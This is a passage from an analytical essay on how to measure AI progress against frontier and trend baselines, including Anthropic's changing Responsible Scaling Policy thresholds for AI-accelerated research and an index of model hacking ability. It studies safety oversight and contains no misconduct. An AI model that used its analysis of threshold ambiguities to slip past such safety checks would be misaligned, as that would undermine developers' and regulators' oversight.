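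Such clauses let each company use the others' models to excuse its own. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models with weak safeguards. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change little, since the other two would remain. Yet if all three withdrew their models, the danger would be gone. No single company can remove its rivals' models, but a regulator could, and so could the three companies acting together.

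The same reasoning applies over time. If companies take turns releasing models 2 points above the frontier, each can describe its own contribution as small, but after ten releases the frontier has risen 20 points, nearly a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. Anthropic's promise to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant partly addresses this, because absolute risk includes the earlier increases. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's gives less protection, because the minimum falls whenever that developer's safeguards get worse.

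### Public and unreleased models

A company that compares itself with the frontier also has to decide whether to count models the public cannot use, such as Mythos Preview in April 2026 or Model 2 in August. The best model available to the public, the best available to selected customers and the best inside any company can all be different.

Suppose the best public model scores 160, and one company has been using a model that scores 168 internally for five months. A rival releases a model that scores 164, and the first company then releases its own. The public frontier has risen by 8 points in perhaps a few weeks, but the research behind the second half of that rise was finished five months ago. Someone tracking only public scores would see a burst of progress now, with no sign of it while the research was under way.

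The public frontier, adjusted for safeguards, is the better reference for misuse by the public. The internal frontier matters more for AI speeding up AI research, because a company can use a model for research without selling it. Outsiders, including competitors, seldom know where the internal frontier is. This makes Anthropic's first commitment hard to apply, since the company needs clear evidence about models that its rivals may be keeping secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. Moonshot avoided part of the difficulty by comparing K3.1 Pro with closed models that had been public for three months, a delay that also gives defenders some time to prepare.

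### When every developer speeds up

Even with perfect information, measuring jumps against the frontier can miss an acceleration that all developers share. Suppose six developers each release two models a year at evenly spaced times, and every release sets a record. The frontier rises by one point per release, or 12 points a year, until every developer's pace doubles.

| Case | Releases a year | Frontier jump per release | Gain over the developer's previous model | Frontier's rise in a year |
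|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 12 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Double pace, same schedule | 12 | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| Double pace, twice as many releases | 24 | 1 | 6 | 24 |

Suppose the yearly rise in scores doubles. If the release schedule stays the same, the frontier jump grows from 1 point to 2, which is hard to detect when each score is uncertain by three points. The gain over each developer's own previous model grows from 6 points to 12, which is much easier to detect. If developers also release twice as often, the two figures stay at 1 and 6. A rule that reacts to frontier jumps of 4 points would not trigger before the doubling or under either schedule after it, and it would not have triggered on any of the seven records in Epoch AI's series. Only the yearly rise shows the doubling under both schedules, and measuring it requires fitting a trend.

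The yearly rise does not show which company is speeding up, because the frontier combines different companies' models. METR's October assessment reached different results for Anthropic and for all developers together. Companies can check their own records for a speed-up. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. The news site Decrypt reported that month that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and more organisational investment.

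That explanation is plausible, but a frontier comparison could neither support nor refute it. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on November 29 the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more of the credit, calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two accounts are compatible if something else was slowing progress, or if the situation has changed since October. The article also links AI's help to more frequent releases, which would divide Google's progress into smaller steps and make an acceleration harder to find in its frontier jumps.

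## Comparison with an extrapolated trend

Analysts can also compare a new model's score with the score that past progress would predict for its release date. Because the predicted score rises with time, analysts are less likely to mistake steady progress over a long gap between releases for a jump, and they can still detect an acceleration shared by every developer. But the result depends on which past models they include, what type of curve they fit to those models' scores and how far they extend it.

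### Fitting the line

The first choice is which models represent past progress. For the AECI, Anthropic takes each model's highest score across its reasoning and effort settings and keeps only models that raised the company's own record. This prevents small, cheap models from lowering the trend line, but it leaves few data points and still requires judgement. Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 in the summer of 2026, nominally the company's highest result, but Anthropic treated it as a non-frontier model because the score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's 161.3. By September, however, Anthropic was calling Opus 5 its previous frontier.

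The next step is to fit a straight line:

expected score = a + b × time

The usual method, least squares, chooses the intercept a and slope b that minimise the sum of the squared distances between the scores and the line. The slope b is the pace. The analyst extends the line to the new model's release date and converts the new score's distance from it into months ahead of trend. The fit has to exclude the new model, because including its score would pull the line towards it and hide part of the jump.

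Ordinary models also miss the line by a little. A 95% prediction interval is a range that should contain the next score 95% of the time if nothing has changed:

expected score ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here n is the number of models in the fit, xᵢ are their release dates, x̄ is the average of those dates and x₀ is the new model's release date. The value s is the typical distance of the old scores from the line, found by summing their squared distances, dividing by n − 2 and taking the square root. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and accounts for the uncertainty in estimating s from few points. It is 2.45 for eight models and 4.30 for four.

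The 1 under the root is the new model's own scatter around the line, which more past data would not reduce. The 1/n reflects uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term reflects uncertainty about its slope, and it grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data, because an error in the slope shifts the predicted score more the further the line is extended. The table shows the interval for models released three months apart that typically miss the line by 1.5 points.

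| Models in the fit | Interval 2 months after the last one | Interval 12 months after the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±9.5 points | ±17.4 points |
| 8 | ±4.6 points | ±5.8 points |
| 16 | ±3.6 points | ±3.9 points |

With a line fitted to four models, a score nine points above it would be unremarkable even two months later. With sixteen models, the interval is already close to its minimum of about ±3 for that much scatter.

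The formula assumes that the trend is straight and that the errors are unrelated, which is doubtful for a series that includes only records. It also produces false alarms, because one normal release in 40 will land above a 95% interval by chance. A company that checks eight releases a year therefore has roughly an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Straight lines, exponentials and log scales

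Time horizons show how much the shape of the trend line matters. Suppose three models, released six months apart, have horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours. For a model released six months later, a straight line fitted to those figures predicts 10.7 hours, while an exponential predicts 16. A model that reaches 16 hours is therefore exactly on the exponential trend but almost 11 months ahead of the linear one.

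On a logarithmic scale, every doubling has the same height, so horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours become 1, 2 and 3, and a straight line through them reaches 4, or 16 hours. With perfect data, this is the same as fitting an exponential. With noisy data, the results differ somewhat. A fit in hours is dominated by the newest models, because their ordinary deviations from the trend are largest in hours, while a fit on the log scale treats a 50% deviation the same at 2 hours as at 8. The intervals also differ, because an error of one doubling either way is symmetric on the log scale but runs from 8 to 32 hours around an expected 16.

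The sensible scale is the one on which past progress has followed a straight line with roughly even scatter. That has been the log scale for time horizons and the linear scale for capability indexes. An analyst who chooses the scale after seeing the new score can make the same release look ordinary or extraordinary.

### Measuring jumps in years

The research group AI Impacts applied much the same arithmetic to older technologies to learn how often progress jumps. By 2020 it had examined 37 technological trends, including building height, bridge span and the speed of transatlantic messages. It extended each earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential, and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate.

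AI Impacts counted jumps worth at least ten years of progress at the previous rate as substantial, and those worth at least a hundred years as large. It found ten events that it judged to have produced a large, robust jump on some measure, and 53 that produced smaller or less robust jumps. The ten included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge and nuclear weapons.

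Whether nuclear weapons departed from the historical trend depends on the measure. They were an enormous jump in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. AI has a similar problem, since a developer can get a higher score by making a larger and more expensive model.

The thresholds themselves don't carry over to AI. Dividing by the previous rate makes the same jump look bigger in a slower field. A gain of 6 index points would be ten years' progress on a trend that rose by 0.6 points a year, but only about five months' progress at Anthropic's recent pace. No release in this period came close to being ten years ahead of trend. A lead of several months can still matter a great deal to a company whose safeguards take that long to build.

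### Mythos Preview against Anthropic's own line

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the AECI scores of its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it, which is 5.8 / 13.6 × 12, or 5.1 months ahead of trend. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above it, or less than a month ahead, which Anthropic judged to be within the error of the historical trend.

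The five-month figure is more reliable than the scores behind it. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant, points out that Anthropic at first set the scale wrongly by giving 130 points to the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the first, which has the same name. Anthropic corrected this in the Opus 4.7 card. The mistake made recent scores too high, which may partly explain why Mythos Preview's score fell from about 161 on the first chart to about 159 later. But stretching the scale multiplies the gap and the slope by the same factor, so the number of months stays the same.

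Changing the set of benchmarks also shifted the models' scores more than the gaps between them. Anthropic assessed Opus 4.8 with 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it used for earlier launches. On this smaller set, Mythos Preview scored 158.3 and Opus 4.7 scored 154.1. That 4.2-point lead is close to the lead of about 4.5 points implied by their earlier distances from the trend line.

It is harder to decide whether a 5.8-point gap is outside the normal range. Eight models at three-month intervals with a typical miss of 1.5 points gave an interval of ±4.6, which would put Mythos Preview outside the range. With a typical miss of 2 points, Mythos Preview would be just inside. Its score was also unusually uncertain, because most benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic later put the score's 95% interval at 156.2 to 162.8. Combining that uncertainty with the ±4.6 gives about ±5.7, almost exactly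 the gap. This counts some measurement error twice, however, because the scatter of the older models already includes their own measurement error.

Anthropic's intervals may be too narrow. The company refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the spread of the results. For a simple average, leaving out a random fifth of the items produces only about half the spread that drawing an entirely new set would. Mythos Preview was probably above the old trend, but one score is not enough to determine by how much.

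The size of the lead also depends on how the model is dated. Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos Preview internally since February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Counting from that date would add six weeks to the lead, for a total of about six and a half months. That would be fair only if Anthropic dated the eight earlier models the same way. Even then, the early version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic scored.

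The same result sounds more dramatic in hours. The consultant fitted a straight line between AECI scores and the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and the fit was very close. It predicted a horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview and 19 for Opus 4.7. By the same conversion, Anthropic's old trend would have reached about 15 hours by early April, so Mythos Preview was 25 hours above the trend, though still five months ahead of it. METR could not check the 40-hour prediction because the longest task in its suite takes 30 hours. The predicted horizon at an 80% success rate, 5.5 hours, was within the measurable range.

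### Why Mythos could also be on trend

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported outside estimates from that spring that put Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch AI's public ECI, in line with the trend. Epoch AI had not yet published its own score. Todd suspected that the two indexes gave different results because Anthropic's contained more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, while the top of Epoch AI's index depended more on mathematics.

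A reader's comment under the article offered a simpler explanation. The outside estimate converted Anthropic's own scores to the public scale so that readers could compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google. It therefore could not confirm or contradict the AECI. The verdict changed because the trend line was based on the best models of the whole industry instead of Anthropic's past models.

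A rough calculation supports this. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and the public frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so extending the trend gives about 159 in April 2026. An estimate of 161 is less than two points above that, which is well within the error. Todd had also heard that the estimate was slightly too high.

Epoch AI's later scores allow a better test, because they don't depend on Anthropic's. Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5, scored 162.5 in June, compared with 161.7 on the same rough industry line. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had placed on its old trend, was about 3.6 points below the industry line and 4.75 points below Fable 5. Both verdicts were therefore right, since the Mythos models were well ahead of Anthropic's earlier progress and roughly on the industry's trend.

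This makes catching up a plausible explanation for at least part of the jump, as Todd also suggested. Something may still have changed at Anthropic, since a company can catch up by speeding up its research. Anthropic's own trend line is the right one for judging whether AI is accelerating the company's research, and the industry line helps show which explanations are possible. The industry line is better for judging whether the world reached a given level of general capability unexpectedly early, and by that measure the Mythos models were not very surprising.

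### Ahead of trend at hacking

A model can be on trend overall but far ahead in one field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a separate index and compared models with the linear trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months. Intervals like the first are often lopsided because the lead in months is the gap in index score divided by the trend's slope, which is uncertain. If the true slope is shallower than estimated, the same gap equals many more months of progress.

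Most of the benchmarks measure whether a model can exploit a flaw. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from newer tests that left room for higher scores, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. It already scored near the maximum on older tests, such as Cybench and CyberGym, which hid its advantage over GPT-5.5.

Some of the argument over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 arose because people had tested two versions under one name. An early checkpoint was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger, and the seven-month figure refers to that version.

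Epoch AI had to estimate the highest achievable score on some tests. ExploitGym contains 898 flaws, but its makers thought that only 60–70% of them could be turned into the required attack, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. Without this correction, impossible tasks will count as very hard ones, and the index will understate the capability of the best models. In this case, the result hardly changed for any assumed maximum of 50% or more.

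The trend was misleading for finding flaws, which is a different skill from exploiting them. At 21 organisations, the number of serious recorded vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme for securing important software included up to $100 million in usage credits, so the partners were probably searching much harder than before. Extending the 2025 figures gives a fair expectation only if the effort stays the same. The maintainers of curl, which had been heavily audited and already scanned by several AI tools, received one low-severity flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concluded that the leap in exploiting flaws was clear, but that earlier models had already been very good at finding them.

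### A one-time gain or a faster trend

Anthropic's trend line steepened with Mythos Preview, to between 1.86 and 4.3 times its earlier slope, depending on where the company put the break. This could have been a one-time jump from moving to a larger model, or the start of faster progress.

Todd noted that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company can bring forward several months of progress by training an unusually big model, but it cannot multiply the size by five every few months. Mowshowitz drew the same conclusion in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* when the next Opus model fell almost exactly on the old trend line. On this view, the gap between the two models shows how much capability the extra size added. Opus 4.8, released in May, was also on the old line.

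These two models are weaker evidence against a faster trend than they may seem. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 only nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview had little time to help build it. If better models were speeding up research, the effect would appear first in models that Anthropic developed later.

Mythos 5 was a better test. It came nine weeks after Mythos Preview, which had scored 158.9 in the same results. The old pace would have added 2.3 points in that time, giving 161.3, and double that pace would have given 163.6. Mythos 5 scored 161.29. Anthropic argued that a self-reinforcing acceleration should have carried it further from the old trend, and called the result inconsistent with compounding gains. That conclusion is too strong, because the model's 95% interval ran from 157.3 to 165.4, which includes the score expected at double the pace. The result mildly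 favours a level jump over compounding gains.

The pattern repeated with Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic refitted the index, which put Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 and Mythos 5 at 159.46, a gain of 2.5 points in about twelve weeks. The gain would have been 3.1 points at the old pace and 6.3 at double that pace. Measured against Mythos 5's score from the earlier fit, 161.29, the gain would have been only 0.7 points. Anthropic now interpreted the evidence as showing that Mythos Preview had caused a one-time upward shift in the entire trend line.

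That makes a level jump the better reading of the scores up to September, but it doesn't prove that size caused the jump. Opus 5 was the first model of its class above the old trend, roughly level with Mythos 5. If only size separated the two lines, a new Opus model should have stayed on the lower one. Opus 5 may have been larger than its predecessors, Anthropic may have trained it on a Mythos model's answers, or the research that improved Mythos may have spread to the smaller models. The Opus line itself may also have begun to rise faster. Anthropic said the picture was not conclusive.

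Anthropic explained the spring's jump differently. In April, after interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but it withheld the details from the public. Readers cannot tell from the scores whether a gain came from research or from model size.

A general index could also fail to show an acceleration that began in the skills most useful for AI research. METR told Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 had done markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at speeding up the training of a small language model, and that this was consistent with an above-trend gain in some research skills. METR also said that Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks, and that Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level on work that needed more judgement.

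Even a one-time gain has lasting consequences for planning. If the trend line has moved up by 5.8 points and kept its old slope, every later model reaches a given score about five months earlier than the trend in Anthropic's records up to Opus 4.6 would have implied.

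## Which past period sets the normal pace

A model's distance from the trend line shows how far ahead that one model is. To find out whether progress has sped up, an analyst calculates the slope ratio, which is the recent pace divided by the pace in an earlier baseline period. AI has progressed faster in some years than in others, so two analysts who have the same scores but choose different baselines can disagree about whether the pace has doubled.

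### Four baselines

A fixed baseline is a period whose dates never change. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement uses one, comparing new progress with the time a model generation took in 2024. Everyone can work out in advance what pace would cross such a threshold. But the old period becomes less relevant as companies grow, and a speed-up they bought with larger budgets years ago still counts as abnormal.

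A rolling baseline covers a recent period, such as the last two years, and moves forward with time. It adjusts to larger budgets and better methods, but also to any acceleration that lasts long enough. An analyst can instead use the fastest pace that a developer or the industry has sustained for some minimum time. This avoids a false alarm when progress returns to a speed it has reached before.

The no-AI baseline is what the pace of progress would have been if AI had not helped with the research. It is the most direct comparison for a rule about AI speeding up AI research, but nobody can observe it.

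Suppose a capability index rose by 8 points a year from 2018 through 2023, by 15 points a year in 2024 and 2025, and by 24 points in 2026. Suppose also that analysts estimate it would have risen by only 11 points in 2026 without AI's help, because gains from the discovery that drove the previous two years' growth were running out.

| Baseline | Normal pace, points a year | Slope ratio in 2026 | Has the pace doubled? |
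|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 2018–2023 | 8 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Rolling, last two years | 15 | 1.6 | No |
| Fastest pace sustained for two years | 15 | 1.6 | No |
| No-AI | 11 | 2.2 | Yes |

The rolling baseline and the fastest sustained pace give the same ratio here only because the last two years were also the fastest. If the 15-point years had come first and the 8-point years later, the rolling baseline would have given a ratio of 3.0, while the fastest sustained pace would still have given 1.6.

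A longer baseline also reduces the effect of measurement error. If each score could be off by 3 points either way, a baseline of 12 points a year, measured from two scores a year apart, is 12 give or take 4.2, and a new pace of 24 could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.1 times as fast. If the two scores are six years apart, the baseline is 12 give or take 0.7, and the new pace is between 1.9 and 2.1 times as fast. But a baseline that long may reflect industry conditions that no longer hold.

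### Time-horizon trends from different starting dates

METR's time horizons show how much the starting date matters. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it published doubling times for three periods on both the old set and the new one. The ranges in brackets are METR's confidence intervals, where it gave them.

| Models released | Doubling time, 170 old tasks | Doubling time, 228 new tasks | Doublings a year, new tasks |
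|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 1.9 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 2.8 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 4.1 |

On the new tasks, the pace since 2024 was 2.2 times the pace since 2019, but only 1.5 times the pace since 2023. In January, an analyst who treated the whole period since 2019 as normal would have concluded that the pace of progress had already more than doubled. Even that comparison understates the speedup, because the period since 2019 includes the fast recent years.

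Small differences in doubling time also lead to large differences in time horizon. A five-hour horizon grows to about 16 hours in a year if it doubles every 7 months, and to about 54 hours if it doubles every 3.5 months. A model that reached 30 hours at the end of that year would be six months ahead of the slower trend and three months behind the faster one.

At the start of 2026, forecasters had to choose which past period to extrapolate from. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made in January, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, at roughly five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra was unsure whether the recent pace was really faster and raised the median forecast to 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, then had a measured horizon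 of about 12 hours.

Starting from five hours, the long-run doubling time of 197 days predicts 6.5 hours by the release of Opus 4.6, and the recent doubling time of 89 days predicts 9 hours. Opus 4.6 was therefore more than five months ahead of the long-run trend but only about one month ahead of the recent one. The interval around its estimate was very wide and included both predictions.

Recent baselines fit current conditions better, but they are unstable. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically, and judged that progress was perhaps 50% faster than it used to be. Five months later, METR's figure for models since 2024, which covered the autumn's releases, including Opus 4.5, was 109 days on the old tasks,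 shorter than his figure for either year. The longer baselines hardly changed as more models came out. Poleg's chart, which uses METR's results up to April 2026, gives doubling times of 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023.

Changing the test can also change the baseline. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because it had changed the tasks. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty. If an analyst took the baseline from the old tasks and the recent pace from the new ones, progress would appear to have sped up by about a quarter, even with no change in the models.

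The solution is to remeasure the old models on the new test, but this gets harder as the models age. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, partly because some older models are no longer available and others would need major changes to their tools. It therefore used the old scores for those three in its figure since 2019 on the new tasks. A rule with a distant baseline will increasingly depend on measurements that nobody can repeat.

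A doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress in every period. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. The frontier crossed most of that range between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour in early 2025, so some of the doublings in those two years may have been unusually easy. If so, a baseline that starts in 2023 or 2024 is too fast, and later progress measured against it will look slower than it is. This probably doesn't fully explain the faster trend, because progress on Epoch AI's index has also been faster since 2024.

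### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic has used three different baselines for its threshold on automated AI research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from February 24, set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This fixed baseline left little room for ordinary progress. When Anthropic published this version, the pace since 2024, measured by METR's time horizons, was already more than twice the long-run pace. However, fast progress alone would not have crossed the threshold, because a model had to be able to cause the speedup.

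Readers soon noticed that the sentence was also ambiguous. Anthropic explained on its policy page that it could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. The company meant the first, which is far harder to achieve.

In the policy's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold because computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple. Doubling that pace means 81-fold growth in a year. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, computing power still triples, so algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold. Algorithms must then improve three times as fast as before, making three years of normal progress in one.

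Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, links this to researchers' productivity with a simple model in which their labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally. The speed of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times as much, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Doubling the labour would speed up algorithmic progress by 41% and overall progress by about 21%. Under the second reading of version 3.0, a company might therefore have crossed the threshold with progress only a fifth faster than normal.

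Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled this on April 2 and replaced the baseline with the rate that Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". It also added a second way to cross the threshold, regardless of pace, for models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic described the changes as mostly clarification but acknowledged in its changelog that some of the changes to this threshold were substantive. Moving from a dated period to a hypothetical one was substantive, because outsiders could at least try to measure progress from 2018 to 2024, whereas only Anthropic has most of the information needed to estimate what it would have achieved without AI.

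Versions 3.2 and 3.3 dealt with other matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, keeps the no-AI baseline and adds a second, the fastest extended pace the company has observed without significant help from AI. Progress now has to be twice as fast as both. Assuming that AI did not help significantly before 2026, each of the three versions gives a different threshold for the invented index above.

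| Version | Baseline | Baseline pace | Pace needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February | 2018–2024 | 8 or 9 | 16 or 18 |
| 3.1, April | No-AI | 11 | 22 |
| 3.4, July | The higher of the no-AI pace and the fastest extended pace | 15 | 30 |

The first row has two values because "2018 – 2024" could end at the start of 2024 or include that year. The invented pace of 24 points a year would cross the February and April versions of the threshold but not the July version. A different history would change the numbers, but the July test of pace would still be at least as hard to meet as the April one, because adding a second baseline can only raise the requirement. Even so, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15, a week after the change, had already crossed the threshold.

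### The July 2026 wording, clause by clause

The condition on pace in version 3.4 comes down to one line:

observed or expected pace ≥ 2 × the higher of (no-AI pace, fastest extended pace without significant AI help)

The words "observe or expect" allow Anthropic to act before a faster trend is clear from the scores. A company that waited for several models to confirm the trend might learn of a feedback loop only after it was well under way. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared the threshold met in November because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current ones. But outsiders cannot check an expectation against a chart, and the policy doesn't specify how far ahead the company should look.

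Only the pace of "aggregate capabilities" counts, so a model far ahead of trend only at hacking would not qualify. The policy does not specify a measure of aggregate capability. Its example uses effective compute, but the index Anthropic publishes in its system cards is the AECI, and the two may not agree. If each tenfold rise in effective compute adds fewer index points than the last, the growth rate of effective compute could double, as in the 81-fold example, while that of the index less than doubled.

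"Double" the normal pace means two years' progress in one year. At the normal rate of ninefold growth a year, that is 81-fold growth. Doubling the yearly growth factor would give 18-fold growth, which is only 1.3 times the normal pace because it would take about 16 months at the normal rate.

The two baselines prevent different mistakes. Suppose a company's fastest extended pace was 14 points a year, and it then buys enough chips to expect 18 points a year even without AI. If the past record were the only baseline, 28 points a year would count as a doubling, even though more than a quarter of the increase came from the chips. The no-AI baseline raises the requirement to 36. The fastest extended pace matters when progress without AI would have slowed. Cotra summarises the rule as doubling the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which is correct only when the no-AI pace is the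 lower of the two.

The extended pace must cover at least three model generations, but the policy doesn't define a generation or specify how to count three. Suppose a developer releases models in months 0, 3, 9 and 15, with scores of 140, 146, 150 and 154. If three generations means three models, the first three give a pace of 10 points in nine months, or 13.3 a year. If it means three steps from one model to the next, all four models count, and the pace is 14 points in fifteen months, or 11.2 a year. A doubling would mean 26.7 points a year under the first count and 22.4 under the second.

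Measurement error also tends to inflate the pace of whichever stretch looks fastest. If the true pace was always 12 points a year, but errors made one three-generation stretch look like 15, the threshold would rise from 24 to 30. Requiring a longer minimum stretch would reduce this bias.

The phrase about significant AI contributions is the hardest to apply because somebody has to choose the date when AI began to make a real difference. Only progress before that date counts towards the baseline, so gains made with AI's help don't raise it. In the invented history, if AI's help became significant at the start of 2024, the fastest pace before then is 8 points a year. If it became significant only at the end of 2025, the fastest earlier pace is 15. On this baseline alone, a pace of 24 crosses the threshold in the first case but not in the second. METR made a similar choice when it assessed Anthropic.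 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Plausibility is a low standard of proof, which suits an early warning. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, but version 3.4 requires that this seem likely. A company that believed the pace of progress had doubled but would not increase further could therefore conclude that it had not crossed the threshold.

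### When the pace has not changed

Anthropic revised the threshold in July because people had asked about a case in which progress looks abnormal compared with the no-AI baseline but normal compared with the historical record. Suppose progress continues at its historical rate of 12 points a year but would have fallen to 6 without AI. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before.

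Under version 3.1, this could have crossed the threshold, since progress is double what Anthropic would have expected without AI. Under version 3.4 it does not, because the fastest extended pace is 12 and progress would have to reach 24. Anthropic explains in the changelog that if factors unrelated to AI keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, there could be a strong argument that the trend will continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. The company wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement rather than a constant pace of progress.

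Research often gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. Cotra points out that the human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate, so AI's help would have to keep increasing just to maintain a faster pace. Even at a steady pace, AI may be doing a growing share of the work because each new gain takes more work. If so, that growing share would not be a sign of a coming explosion.

The argument assumes that the two forces will keep cancelling each other out, but nothing keeps a shortage of chips or good ideas in balance with improvements in AI. In the next example, AI's help grows every year while progress without it slows. In the fifth year, AI triples the pace, and the table gives three possibilities for the pace without it.

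| Year | Pace without AI | AI multiplies the pace by | Actual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.0 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.5 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.0 | 12 |
| 5, slowdown continues | 4 | 3.0 | 12 |
| 5, slowdown stops | 6 | 3.0 | 18 |
| 5, slowdown reverses | 12 | 3.0 | 36 |

For four years, someone watching only the actual pace would see nothing unusual. If a chip shortage had caused the slowdown and new data centres then ended the shortage, progress would triple within a year. AI would have been building up this threefold effect since year 2, but the data centres would seem to have caused it, even though they only restored the old conditions. The pace would cross the threshold only when the chips arrived, possibly too late for the company to prepare safeguards.

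Two parts of the policy weaken this objection. Anthropic can act on what it expects, so a company that foresaw the data centres could declare the threshold met in advance. And if its models became able to replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost, it would meet the threshold by the other route, whatever the pace. But AI can double the pace of research long before it can replace every researcher. In year 4, half of the company's progress would depend on AI, yet the models would not count as "highly capable" under the policy, and the requirement for outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report would not apply.

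Anthropic's exclusion therefore makes sense as a definition of runaway progress but is risky as the only warning of it. Anthropic suggests in the same policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible. A company could base one of these on the no-AI comparison. In the example, it would raise a first alarm in year 4, when progress was twice as fast as it would have been without AI, and reserve the full requirements for an actual acceleration.

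A no-AI threshold would still need a credible estimate of the pace without AI. One method is to ask researchers how much more productive AI makes them and to convert the answer with a model such as Cotra's:

overall speed-up = (1 + Lˢ) / 2

Here L is the multiple by which AI raises researchers' output, and s is the weight of their labour in algorithmic progress. Computing power for experiments makes up the rest. The 1 stands for growth in training compute, which continues at its old rate, and the 2 reflects the assumption that compute and algorithms normally contribute equally. If AI makes researchers nine times as productive and labour has a weight of one half, progress is twice as fast, and a pace of 12 would have been 6 without AI. If labour has a weight of only three tenths, progress is about 1.5 times as fast, and the pace without AI would have been about 8. The same survey answer could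 therefore mean that the company's progress has doubled or that it has not, depending on the weight given to labour.

Even with a perfect model, it is unclear what the imaginary company without AI would have done. It might have hired more people or spent its AI budget on experiments. The more it could have made up for the missing AI, the faster it would have progressed, and the smaller the speed-up from AI.

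### METR's forecasting definition and Google DeepMind's wording

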